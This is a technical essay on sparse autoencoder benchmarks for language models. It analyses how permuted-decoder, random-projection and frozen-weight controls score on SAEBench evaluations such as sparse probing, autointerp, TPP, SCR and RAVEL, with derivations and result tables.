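Shuffling the decoder leaves the encoder unchanged. Every latent is active on the same tokens and with the same strength as before, so L0 needs no matching, and an encoder-only benchmark can't detect the change. The set of decoder vectors also stays the same, so shuffling doesn't affect measures that are free to match them up again. The shuffled SAE scores the same as the original on both of Chanin's measures of true quality on artificial activations. One finds the best pairing of decoder vectors with true feature directions and averages the cosine similarities. The other compares when each latent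 is active with when a feature is present.

A measure of this kind needs random vectors as its control. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* examines whether SAEs trained from different random seeds learn similar decoder vectors, and compares each similarity score with that of a random dictionary. In some experiments with little training, reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level.

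In interventions, another latent's decoder vector can be a fairer control than a random vector. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) examines attempts to stop a model revealing personal information by pushing its activations along a latent's decoder vector. A random direction in a large space is almost perpendicular to the directions in which activations normally vary, so pushing along it might disrupt the model simply by producing activations unlike its normal ones. As a second control, the experimenters used the decoder vectors of 20 other latents from the same SAE, applied at the same tokens and with the same strength, so only the direction differed. A permuted decoder has the same advantage because its vectors were also fitted to the model's activations during training.

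A shuffle can test the pairing between latents and decoder vectors, but not how much training improved the vectors themselves. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses a similar control when testing whether the effect of removing a latent carries over to the matching latent in another SAE. In the three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed. None of 4,608 pairs passed after the experimenters shuffled the matches but left both SAEs intact. The paper notes that this control changes only the matching, so it doesn't isolate any effect of decoder learning.

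### Why some benchmarks reject a shuffle easily

The damage in the three-latent example is typical. Suppose the constant term equals the average activation, the decoder vectors are nearly perpendicular and equally long, and the original reconstruction is good. The shuffled sum then has about the same length as the original but points in an unrelated direction. If $s$ is the activation minus its average, and $s'$ is the shuffled sum, the squared error is

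$$\lVert s - s' \rVert^2 \approx \lVert s \rVert^2 + \lVert s' \rVert^2 \approx 2\,\lVert s \rVert^2$$

so the explained variance is about $1 - 2 = -1$, worse than returning the average activation every time. Decoder vectors in real SAEs aren't all nearly perpendicular, so the exact figure will differ.

Some evaluations feed the reconstruction back into the language model. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replace the model's activation at one layer with a pretrained SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure the change in next-token prediction loss. A shuffled decoder would give the remaining layers an activation that bears little relation to the original, so the loss should change much more.

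Any benchmark that feeds the reconstruction back into the model can therefore give a permuted decoder a low score without testing whether the latents are meaningful. RAVEL is an example because it doesn't add the reconstruction error back. Suppose the experimenters try to make the model place Paris in Japan. With a shuffled decoder, the activation they put back is badly wrong before they edit anything, so the model may fail to answer. A low score would then be much stronger evidence that RAVEL is sensitive to bad reconstructions than that it measures whether a latent represents a country.

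TPP and SCR avoid this problem because they add the error back. If the experimenters set latent 1 to zero in the three-latent example, the intact SAE changes the activation from $(2,0,1)$ to $(0,0,1)$ and removes exactly what latent 1 stood for. The shuffled SAE gives

$$(2,0,1) - 2\,(0,1,0) = (2,-2,1)$$

Ablating a latent with a shuffled decoder leaves in place the part that should have been removed and changes a different entry. If the shuffled decoder scores poorly on TPP or SCR, the likely reason is that the ablation removed the wrong directions for the chosen latents. That is more informative than a poor score caused by bad reconstruction, though a benchmark could still score the shuffled decoder poorly without distinguishing a good SAE from a mediocre one.

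A harder test would use a control that still reconstructs well. Frozen baselines come closer because their unfrozen parameters are trained to fit the frozen ones. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, a JumpReLU SAE with random, frozen decoder vectors reached an explained variance of 0.58, compared with 0.85 for full training.

### How much learned content survives

The table below orders the controls by how much of a working SAE remains, from least to most. Ordering them by the number of learned weights would give a different result, because an SAE with a permuted decoder has more learned weights than one with a frozen decoder, even though its encoder and decoder no longer match.

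One control is an SAE whose decoder vectors must stay close to their random initial directions. Korznikov and colleagues require a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between each vector and its initial direction.

The control with a randomised language model comes last because its SAE is fully trained. Unlike the others, it tests whether the SAE's score depends on what the language model has learned.

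| Control | What survives | What is random or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The SAE's size and design | Every weight, and usually L0 |
| L0-matched random weights | The size, design and L0 | Every weight |
| Permuted decoder | The encoder, and the decoder vectors as a set | Which decoder vector belongs to which latent |
| Frozen encoder or decoder | The parts that train, fitted to the frozen part | The frozen part |
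| Decoder held near its start | The encoder, and limited changes to the decoder vectors | Most of each decoder vector's direction |
| Intact SAE on a randomised model | The whole SAE | Weights of the language model |

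## Which benchmarks cannot tell these controls from a trained autoencoder?

Three of the six SAEBench evaluations in Chanin's audit (sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp) can't distinguish an SAE with a permuted decoder from the intact SAE. All six scored the L0-matched random projection below the intact SAE, although on TPP the gap was only about 1.5 times the noise. The three failures to detect the permuted decoder follow from how the scores work, so they would recur with any language model and any SAE of the usual design. The other results are measurements on a single SAE.

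### The experiment

Chanin compared his two controls with the SAE he had built them from, a Gemma-2-2b SAE in Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection. He ran every evaluation three times on each control and on the original SAE, using different random seeds, and recomputed the language model's activations each time so that no run reused another's data.

To save computing time, he cut down three of the evaluations. Sparse probing used three of SAEBench's eight default datasets (biographies, product reviews and news articles), which left out source code and language identification. SCR used only the biographies, which supply four of its usual eight label pairs. Autointerp tested 200 latents instead of 1,000.

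The table gives the average score and its spread over the runs. The probes use five latents, TPP and SCR remove ten, and the RAVEL score is disentanglement. The last column comes from another part of the audit, in which Chanin ran the same trained SAE five times in the full configuration.

| Evaluation | Trained SAE | Permuted decoder | L0-matched random projection | Trained SAE, full configuration |
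|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 ± 0.004 | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.744 ± 0.008 | 0.871 ± 0.004 |
| Sae-probes | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.745 ± 0.003 | 0.806 ± 0.001 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 ± 0.010 | 0.790 ± 0.005 | 0.694 ± 0.012 | 0.820 ± 0.003 |
| TPP | 0.046 ± 0.029 | 0.004 ± 0.008 | 0.002 ± 0.004 | 0.037 ± 0.015 |
| SCR | 0.208 ± 0.025 | −0.002 ± 0.039 | −0.002 ± 0.001 | 0.287 ± 0.009 |
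| RAVEL | 0.697 ± 0.004 | 0.290 ± 0.002 | 0.291 ± 0.002 | 0.696 ± 0.003 |

Chanin attributes the differences between the first and last columns to the reduced configuration. That is plausible for sparse probing, SCR and autointerp, where he changed the tasks or the number of latents. It doesn't explain the difference in sae-probes, which scored 0.881 here and 0.806 in the full configuration, because he lists no reduction for that evaluation. But all three SAEs were tested on the same tasks, so comparisons among the first three columns should still be valid.

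The permuted decoder scored within 0.001 of the trained SAE on the first three evaluations. On RAVEL it scored less than half as much as the trained SAE. On SCR it scored zero, which means that removing the chosen latents no longer reduced the probe's bias. It also scored almost zero on TPP, but the trained SAE scored only 0.046, and the difference of 0.042 is about one and a half times the spread of the trained SAE's score.

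The random projection scored 0.114 lower than the trained autoencoder on sparse probing, 0.136 lower on sae-probes and 0.096 lower on autointerp. These gaps are many times the spread, so all three evaluations clearly distinguish the two. The random projection still scores well above zero because random latents carry some information about the text.

### Why a shuffle can't change an encoder-only score

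Suppose an evaluation uses texts $t_1, \dots, t_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and the language model turns the texts into activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Let $E$ be the SAE's encoder, including its thresholds, and $D$ its decoder. If the evaluation takes nothing from the SAE except latent activations, its score has the form

$$S(E, D) = f\big(E(x_1), \dots, E(x_n);\; t_1, \dots, t_n;\; y_1, \dots, y_n;\; r\big)$$

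where $r$ stands for every random choice, such as which texts go into the test set. The decoder doesn't appear on the right-hand side. For any other decoder $D'$, therefore,

$$S(E, D') = S(E, D)$$

The function $f$ can be as complicated as we like. In sparse probing, it includes averaging the latents over tokens, picking the best five, training the probe and measuring its accuracy. In autointerp, it includes one language model that writes descriptions and another that judges them. By the same argument, the score would stay the same even if an experimenter set every decoder vector to zero, which does more damage than a shuffle.

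The two scores are exactly equal only if $r$ is the same for both. Chanin's two sparse probing scores differ by 0.001, and by this argument the difference can only come from randomness in the evaluation. A language-model judge may also give different answers to the same prompt. In his experiments on artificial activations, Chanin left the permuted decoder out of his sparse probing plots because, by the same argument, it would have scored the same as the intact SAE.

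The argument holds only under two conditions. First, the encoder must not use the decoder. This is true of the SAEs described so far but not of Matching Pursuit SAEs, one of the five designs that Chanin trained on artificial activations. A Matching Pursuit SAE selects its active latents by comparing the activation with the decoder vectors, so changing those vectors changes which latents are active.

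Second, no step of the evaluation may use the decoder, even to choose or describe a latent. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2024), which introduced SCR and TPP, included an optional language-model judge. The judge was given passages that activated a latent and the five tokens that the latent most promotes in the model's output. Those tokens depend on the decoder vector, so shuffling the decoder would change them. An autointerp evaluation that included such tokens in its prompts would no longer be encoder-only, and a shuffled decoder might well lower its score.

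### Where the decoder enters

The documentation for *SAE Bench* lists nine evaluations, three more than Chanin tested on the controls. The table shows whether each evaluation uses the decoder to choose which latents to examine or change, and whether it uses the decoder to compute the score.

| Evaluation | To choose latents | To compute the score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | No | No |
| Sae-probes | No | No |
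| Autointerp | No | No |
| TPP | Yes | Yes |
| SCR | Yes | Yes |
| RAVEL | Yes | Yes |
| Absorption (not tested) | Only in part | Yes |
| Unlearning (not tested) | No | Yes |
| Loss recovered (not tested) | Uses all latents | Yes |

Sparse probing and sae-probes use only latent activations to choose latents and train the probe. The sae-probes software, *SAE Probes Benchmark*, can also train a comparison probe on the language model's own activations, without an SAE. Autointerp picks latents at random and uses their activations to find and mark the passages it shows to the language model that interprets them.

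TPP and SCR use the decoder twice. To choose latents, the experimenters give each latent $j$ an attribution score, which estimates how much the latent contributes to a probe's decision. For a linear probe with weights $w$, Karvonen and colleagues define it as

$$I_j = (d_j \cdot w)\,(\bar z_j^{+} - \bar z_j^{-})$$

where $\bar z_j^{+}$ and $\bar z_j^{-}$ are the latent's average activations on texts with and without the concept. The experimenters then set the chosen latents $L$ to zero, which changes the probe's output by

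$$-\sum_{j \in L} z_j\,(d_j \cdot w)$$

A latent can help only if its average activation differs between the probe's two classes of text and its decoder vector $d_j$ has a component along the probe direction $w$. Suppose a latent has an average activation of 4 on biographies of women and 0 on biographies of men, and $d_j \cdot w = 0.5$ for a gender probe. Its attribution is $0.5 \times (4 - 0) = 2$. Another latent responds to semicolons, with an average activation of 3 on both groups and $d_j \cdot w = 0.01$, so its attribution is $0.01 \times (3 - 3) = 0$.

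Swapping their decoder vectors reduces the gender latent's attribution to $0.01 \times 4 = 0.04$, and removing it barely affects the probe. The semicolon latent now has the gender direction, but its attribution is still zero because it is equally active on both groups. Removing it would shift the probe's output by 1.5 on average for both women and men, which would not remove the information about gender.

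With 16,384 latents, some will have a fairly high attribution by luck even after a shuffle, and the experimenters will choose them. The SCR score of −0.002 indicates that removing the ten best didn't help on average. The random projection is even less likely to succeed, because a random direction in 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given probe. If both vectors have length 1, their dot product is typically about $1/\sqrt{2{,}304}$, or 0.02.

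Chanin describes TPP's probes as trained on the SAE's latents, whereas Karvonen and colleagues train them on the language model's activations. Probes that read the latents directly would respond to zeroed latents without the decoder, so TPP would depend only on the encoder and a shuffle would leave it unchanged. The drop from 0.046 to 0.004 fits probes that read the model's activations, though the evidence is only three noisy runs. Chanin also describes SCR differently, with latents selected by average activation alone. If so, the decoder would affect SCR only when the experimenters remove the latents, which is still enough for a shuffle to change the score.

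In RAVEL, the experimenters choose which latents to copy by checking the language model's answers after each edit. Every edit passes through the decoder, so the decoder affects both which latents they copy and the edits the model receives during the test.

The RAVEL results are hard to interpret. The permuted decoder and the random projection scored 0.290 and 0.291, although the first has a fully trained encoder and the second is untrained. A likely reason is that both feed the model a badly wrong activation before any edit, so the quality of the latents hardly matters. Chanin reports only the disentanglement score for the controls, so we can't tell whether the edits failed to change the country, disturbed the other facts, or both.

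Adding the reconstruction error back in RAVEL would help distinguish these explanations. The unedited activation would then be correct for every SAE, so a low score would reflect the edit. Karvonen and colleagues tried this and dropped it because it often lowered disentanglement by about 0.02. That loss is small compared with the 0.407 gap between the trained SAE and the permuted decoder, so the test would be worth running on the controls.

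### What an encoder-only score can support

An encoder-only score is no evidence, by itself, for any claim about decoder vectors. The most important such claim concerns steering, in which a researcher tries to change a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a decoder vector to its activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

Shuffling the decoder vectors among latents leaves the encoder unchanged. Suppose autointerp gives a latent the description "mentions of dogs", which perfectly predicts which passages activate it. After the shuffle, the latent still responds to dogs and the score is still perfect, but its decoder vector may now be one that belonged to a latent for legal contracts. Adding that vector to the activation would push the model towards contracts. The same problem arises when a researcher removes a latent to find out what the model uses it for, because removing the latent subtracts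 its decoder vector.

Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp also can't distinguish between SAE designs that differ only in their decoders. If a developer keeps an SAE's encoder fixed and retrains the decoder with a new method, all three benchmarks would give the old and new versions the same scores, whether the new decoder is better or worse.

The SAEs people use don't have shuffled decoders. Ordinary training fits the encoder and decoder to each other, so a good encoder may be a sign of a good decoder. Chanin found some support for this on artificial activations, where trained SAEs with higher sparse probing scores tended to have decoder vectors closer to the true features. But inferring decoder quality from the score assumes that training has matched the decoder to the encoder, which the score doesn't test. That assumption is weakest for new designs, which are the ones researchers most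 need benchmarks for. Researchers who want to claim that a latent steers the model can test the steering directly.

*AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for methods of controlling language models, scores concept detection and steering separately. It scores detection on labelled examples and steering by having a language model judge the generated text. Readers can then see when a method does well on one and badly on the other, which a single average could hide.

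Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, criticises evaluations that compare an SAE's decoder vectors with known feature directions for conflating a decoder vector's direction with the encoder's behaviour. A decoder vector could point exactly along the "dog" feature, and so score well, even if the encoder activates it on the wrong tokens.

Encoder-only benchmarks can still be good measures of the encoder. If a researcher wants a latent that flags biographies of nurses, the decoder is irrelevant, and 0.857 is the right score for the permuted decoder because its encoder is intact. Karvonen and colleagues classify sparse probing as a test of concept detection, which concerns when latents are active. The proper negative control for detection has a damaged encoder, and the random projection scored clearly lower in all three evaluations. The permuted decoder's passes therefore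 count against using these benchmarks to measure the whole SAE, but not against using them to measure detection.

### Other SAEs and other evaluations

The proof doesn't depend on the language model, the layer or the SAE's size, but the other results might. Chanin ran the controls on one SAE for one layer of one model, and the trained SAE's lead on TPP and SCR could easily be smaller elsewhere. In the full configuration, this SAE scored 0.287 on SCR, while trained SAEs for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.128 and 0.121. On TPP, the GPT-2 and Llama SAEs scored 0.021 and 0.017, so if a control scored zero on TPP for Llama, the trained SAE would lead by only 0.017. Chanin would have needed new data to extend the RAVEL comparison to either model, because SAEBench's RAVEL prompts are specific to Gemma-2-2b.

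He didn't run three of the evaluations on the controls, but the definitions of two of them suggest how a shuffled decoder would score. Loss recovered is measured by feeding the SAE's reconstruction back into the model, so a shuffled decoder should do very badly.

Absorption tests for a specific fault, in which a specialised latent takes over part of a general latent's job. A latent for words beginning with S might stay silent on "snake", for example, because the "snake" latent already supplies that information. For each letter, the experimenters first train a probe on the language model's activations to find the direction $p$ that represents the letter. They then find the letter's main latents by sparse probing, which doesn't involve the decoder, and compute each latent's contribution along $p$, which is $z_j\,(d_j \cdot p)$. On words where the main latents fall short, the absorption score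 is

$$\frac{\text{contribution of other latents}}{\text{contribution of other latents} + \text{contribution of main latents}}$$

Shuffling the decoder would give the main latents unrelated vectors, so their contribution would usually be close to zero and the absorption score close to 1, its worst value.

Unlearning is harder to predict. The experimenters choose latents that are often active on texts about dangerous biology and rarely active on ordinary text, then set their activations to negative values and check whether the model gets more biology questions wrong. With a permuted decoder, this would push the model along unrelated directions, which could also make it worse at biology. To guard against this, SAEBench counts only settings in which the model still correctly answers more than 99% of the questions on other subjects that it got right before. It is unclear whether that would be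 enough to give the permuted decoder a low score.

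## Why does a random projection score above chance?

The L0-matched random projection scored 0.744 on sparse probing because the language model's activations contain much of the information the probe uses, and random directions preserve part of it. Chanin's term for this score, a "no-information floor", is misleading because a probe without information couldn't label about three-quarters of unseen texts correctly.

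The comparison with chance depends on the chance level being close to 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues test each class against the others and state only that at least 20% of a task's examples are positive. If exactly 20% were positive, always answering "no" would be right 80% of the time. The split was probably more even, because a probe on the activation's own entries, with no SAE, averaged only 0.65 at the same layer of Gemma-2-2b, which would be very poor if always answering "no" scored 0.8. This argument doesn't apply to sae-probes, whose 113 datasets may differ more in balance. Part of the control's 0.745 there could come from guessing the more common answer. AUC would be a safer measure because its chance level doesn't depend on the balance.

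### Picking the best of many latents

Sparse probing chooses five latents out of 16,384, and with so many candidates, some will match the labels by luck. To see how much luck can contribute, suppose that every latent is pure noise. A task has 4,000 training texts, and we can assume that half are positive. The difference between a latent's average on the positive texts and its average on the negative ones then has a standard deviation of

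$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2{,}000} + \tfrac{1}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.032$$

measured in units of the latent's own standard deviation. The largest of 16,384 independent Gaussian draws is typically about four standard deviations above the mean, so the luckiest latent shows a difference of about 0.13. If both groups follow bell curves whose centres are $\delta$ standard deviations apart, the best cut-off between them has an accuracy of

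$$\Phi(\delta/2)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\delta = 0.13$, that is about 52.5% on the training texts. With only 100 training texts, the luckiest latent would reach about 66%.

On new texts, the accuracy is 50% in both cases, because the luck doesn't repeat. SAEBench computes the score on 1,000 texts that were not used to choose the latents or train the probe. Selection can therefore explain the 0.744 only if some of the latents carry information.

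### What random directions preserve

William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that a linear map can greatly reduce the number of dimensions while roughly preserving distances. For any $n$ points and any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is a linear map $f$ into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ proportional to $\log n / \varepsilon^2$, such that every pair of points $u$ and $v$ satisfies

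$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert f(u)-f(v)\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2$$

A suitably scaled matrix of random Gaussian numbers does this with high probability. For any one pair, the chance of breaking the inequality is at most

$$2\exp\!\big(-m(\varepsilon^2/4 - \varepsilon^3/6)\big)$$

A sparse probing task has 5,000 texts, which form about 12.5 million pairs. With 16,384 random directions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the chance that any pair violates the inequality is below one in a million, so texts that were far apart almost certainly stay far apart after the projection.

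The random encoder has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so its pre-activations almost surely determine the activation completely. A linear probe given all of them would do as well as a probe on the activation itself. Karvonen and colleagues got 94% accuracy on Pythia-1B with a probe on whole activations.

The control keeps much less than this because of two steps that the lemma doesn't cover. Its threshold sets more than 99% of the latents to zero on each token, and the probe uses only five latents.

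The threshold still leaves a good deal of information about the activation, because it keeps the latents whose directions best match it. With Gaussian encoder weights, two activations of the same length share about half of their active latents if their cosine similarity is 0.9, but fewer than one in a hundred if they are perpendicular. Comparing the lists of active latents therefore shows which activations are similar.

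### Why five latents can be enough

The accuracy of a few random latents depends on the effective dimension of the activations. Suppose a concept corresponds to one direction, along which the positive and negative texts are four standard deviations apart. A probe along this direction has an accuracy of $\Phi(2)$, or about 98%. If a latent's encoder weights have cosine $c$ with the concept direction, the separation along those weights is only $4c$ standard deviations.

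If the activations vary equally in all 2,304 dimensions, the cosine $c$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2{,}304}$, or about 0.021. A typical latent then has an accuracy of about 52%. The best of 16,384 latents has a cosine of about 0.08, four standard deviations from the mean, and an accuracy of 57%.

Now suppose that almost all the variation lies in 50 dimensions. The rest of each random vector hardly matters, because it multiplies numbers that barely change. The cosine within those 50 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.14, and the best of 16,384 is about 0.5. (Four standard deviations would give 0.57, but a cosine can't exceed 1, which makes extreme values rarer than in a Gaussian.)

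| Dimensions with equal variation | Best cosine | Accuracy of the best latent | Accuracy of the best five together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,304 | 0.08 | 57% | 64% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 84% | 94% |

The 50 is an assumption for the example and not a measurement of Gemma-2-2b. The measured 0.744 falls between the two rows, and in this simple model about 600 dimensions would reproduce it. That isn't an estimate of the true number either, since the model ignores the threshold and real concepts differ in how far apart they set the texts. A researcher could measure the effective dimension from the covariance matrix of the activations. If its eigenvalues are $\lambda_i$, a common formula is

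$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

which gives 50 when 50 dimensions have equal variance and the others have none.

Selecting the best latents raises accuracy on unseen texts when the latents carry information, because a few of them happen to point towards the concept. Selection works better with more candidates. The expected best latent is 4.0 standard deviations above the mean with 16,384 latents, 4.3 with 65,536 and 4.9 with a million. A wider SAE would therefore score slightly higher even if it had learned nothing, so the control needs as many latents as the SAE it is compared with.

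### Describing latents that learned nothing

The random projection's 0.694 on autointerp is harder to read. If none of the ten random passages activates the latent, a judge who marks $h$ of the four activating passages correctly and $f$ of the ten wrongly scores

$$\frac{h + (10 - f)}{14}$$

A judge who marks nothing scores 0.714, slightly more than the control's 0.694. The control's score could come from a judge who rarely marks anything, or from one who finds two of the four items that should be marked and wrongly marks two or three of the other ten. Compared with 0.714, the control's score is no evidence that random latents can be described at all.

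But the score for marking nothing is lower if some of the random passages activate the latent. SAEBench draws these passages from 128-token stretches of text, and the average latent is active on 0.76% of tokens. If activations were independent across tokens and the judge saw the whole stretch, about 62% of random passages would contain an active token, and marking nothing would score only 0.27. The real score for marking nothing is probably higher, because many latents are active much less often than the average and activations cluster in particular texts. Still, if some random passages activate the latent, 0.694 might reflect some real success at describing the latents.

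A random projection can be expected to score above chance because the same word tends to produce similar activations wherever it occurs. A random latent that is active on one "river" will often be active on others. The language model that writes the description is given passages with the active tokens marked, and it only has to identify the word they share. "The word 'river'" is then an accurate description of the latent. Most words are rare, so text is already sparse, and this pattern appears without any training. SAEBench also samples only latents that are active at least some of the time, which excludes latents with nothing to describe from the control.

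Sparsity may account for part of a trained SAE's score as well. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAE latents do much better on autointerp than raw entries of the activation, and they call raw entries a notably weak baseline. A raw entry is almost never exactly zero, so asking which passages activate it is not very informative. Thresholding the raw entries would show how much of the gap comes from sparsity alone.

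Reporting the judge's two error rates separately would settle what the score of 0.694 means. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating passages that the judge marks and the share of silent passages that it leaves unmarked. A judge who marks nothing scores 0.5 on this measure, however often the latent is active.

### RAVEL's score for doing nothing

RAVEL has a different kind of floor because its headline score averages cause and isolation. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) mostly restrict its data to prompts the unedited model answers correctly.

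An edit that changes nothing never makes the model place Paris in Japan, so its cause score is zero (or slightly more, if some pairs of cities share a country). It also leaves every other answer unchanged, so its isolation score is 1 and the average is 0.5. An edit that replaced everything about Paris with everything about Tokyo would score 1 on cause and 0 on isolation, which also averages 0.5.

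Several methods in the original paper scored below the baseline of leaving the model alone. On Llama2-7B, with entities the methods hadn't been trained on, swapping the full representation scored 0.405, and an SAE scored 0.486, slightly below the baseline. The best method, which learns a set of directions by training on both goals, scored 0.601.

SAEBench uses the same average, with two differences. It selects the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate, but the unedited model may still get some answers wrong, so its isolation score may start a little below 1. More importantly, SAEBench leaves out the reconstruction error, so even an edit that changes no features replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction. Huang and colleagues warn that this makes an SAE less faithful to the model, and that the problem grows with the SAE's reconstruction loss.

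The score for an edit that does nothing varies between SAEs, and is 0.5 only if the model answers as well from the reconstruction as from the original activations. Both of Chanin's controls scored about 0.29, which is the average of their cause and isolation scores, so the two add up to about 0.58. Even if the cause score was zero, the model correctly answered at most about 58% of the questions that the edit should have left alone. An SAE with no useful latents but a harmless reconstruction would have scored about 0.5, so a lack of meaningful features can't explain the 0.29, which is a sign of damage to the model.

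By the same reasoning, both controls should rise to about 0.5 in a version of RAVEL that adds the error back. The mask that picks which latents to copy is trained for both cause and isolation. With the error added back, a mask that picked no latents would leave the activations unchanged, which preserves isolation. If the trained SAE stayed near 0.70, its lead would shrink from 0.41 to about 0.2.

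SCR and TPP do add the error back, and an empty edit scores exactly zero on both. The random projection scored within 0.002 of zero on each.

### Rescaling the scores

Since the floors differ so much, raw scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable. One remedy is to measure how far an SAE gets from the floor to the ceiling:

$$R = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

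SAEBench already scores some evaluations this way. SCR runs from the biased probe to the oracle. Loss recovered is

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the language model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ the loss with the SAE's reconstruction inserted, and $H_0$ the loss when the experimenters replace the activation with zeros.

With a ceiling of 1 and the random projection as the floor, Chanin's trained SAE gets

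$$\frac{0.858 - 0.744}{1 - 0.744} \approx 0.45$$

on sparse probing. The raw score of 0.858 looks like most of the way to perfection, but the SAE covers less than half of the distance that the random projection leaves. The same calculation gives 0.53 for sae-probes. The table shows how much the other rescaled scores depend on the floor. The last column uses 0.5 for sparse probing, 0.714 for autointerp and 0.5 for RAVEL.

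| Evaluation | Floor: random projection | Floor: permuted decoder | Floor: guessing or doing nothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparse probing | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| Autointerp | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| RAVEL | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.39 |

What a rescaled score means depends on the control. On sparse probing, the score of 0.45 measures how much a trained encoder improves on a random one, while the score of 0.01 against a permuted decoder reflects only that the decoder isn't used in scoring. On RAVEL, the controls' poor reconstructions lower the baseline and inflate the trained SAE's rescaled score, which falls from 0.57 to 0.39 when the baseline is no edit at all.

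A control that keeps some learned content can score nearly as high as the trained SAE, which leaves a rescaled score near zero. Korznikov and colleagues report 0.72 on sparse probing for their fully trained SAE and 0.69 for a frozen baseline, which gives a rescaled score of about 0.10. On RAVEL, the figures are 0.72 and 0.73, so the rescaled score is slightly negative. These rescaled scores measure only the benefit of training the part that the baseline freezes, not whether the SAE learned anything.

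The rescaled score also depends on the ceiling, and no method may be able to reach a score of 1. On RAVEL, the strong supervised method of Karvonen and colleagues scored 0.87. Using 0.87 as the ceiling instead of 1 raises the trained SAE's rescaled score from 0.57 to 0.70.

Rescaling also magnifies noise, because it divides by a smaller range. The spread across Chanin's runs makes the 0.31 for autointerp uncertain by about 0.04. A rescaled score is not the share of features that an SAE has found. In the simple model above, increasing the best cosine from 0.08 to 0.5 raises a latent's accuracy from 57% to 84%, so accuracy is not proportional to the cosine.

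If every SAE in a comparison has the same floor and ceiling, rescaling leaves their order unchanged. The order can change when each SAE gets a control matched to its own size and L0. Suppose one SAE scores 0.86 and its control 0.74, while another scores 0.87 and its control 0.78. The second has the higher raw score, but the first has the higher rescaled score (0.46 versus 0.41), so the first gained more from training.

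## What happens when only part of the autoencoder is random?

An SAE with one random half and one trained half can score nearly as well as a fully trained SAE, though the gap depends on the benchmark and on which half is random. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind and concluded that they match fully trained ones on the standard metrics. Their tables support a weaker claim, because the fully trained SAEs score higher in most comparisons. Only one baseline does about as well on causal editing, and its training is the least constrained.

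### The three frozen baselines

In the frozen-decoder control, the decoder vectors keep their random starting values while the encoder trains normally. The encoder learns which of these random vectors to combine, and in what amounts, to reconstruct each activation. In the frozen-encoder control, the encoder weights stay random while the activation threshold and the decoder vectors train. The random encoder weights largely determine which tokens activate each latent.

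The soft-frozen decoder is less strict. Its vectors start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. After every training step, the software projects any vector past this limit back onto it. The encoder trains without restriction.

The starting vectors are random directions, drawn either uniformly or to follow the covariance of the model's activations. The first two baselines can each use either option, which gives four variants. The fifth is the soft-frozen decoder, which always starts from uniformly random directions.

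Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The SAEs have 32 latents per activation dimension, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They trained each one on 500 million tokens of web text, which took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, so a frozen baseline takes as long to train as a new SAE. The trained SAEs and their baselines used the same data order and hyperparameters. They tried L0 values from 80 to 320, and at 160 they repeated the experiment with three random seeds for two SAE designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

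### The scores behind the headline

In their abstract in the ICML 2026 programme, Korznikov and colleagues compare the baselines with fully trained SAEs on three metrics. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, measured by autointerp, against 0.90 for the trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, measured by RAVEL's disentanglement score.

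The next table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with the spread over the three seeds. The spread for explained variance is at most 0.004.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
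| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 ± 0.010 | 0.768 ± 0.013 | 0.562 ± 0.027 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.731 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |
| Frozen encoder, covariance | 0.112 | 0.609 ± 0.010 | 0.682 ± 0.008 | 0.400 ± 0.039 |

No single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on both probing and causal editing. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on causal editing but only 0.66 on probing.

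Picking the best of five baselines for each metric also slightly favours the baselines, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to overestimate its baseline's true score. If all five were equally good and each average had a standard error of 0.015, the highest would exceed their true score by about 0.017 on average, which is more than half of the 0.03 gap on probing.

### Do the baselines match trained SAEs?

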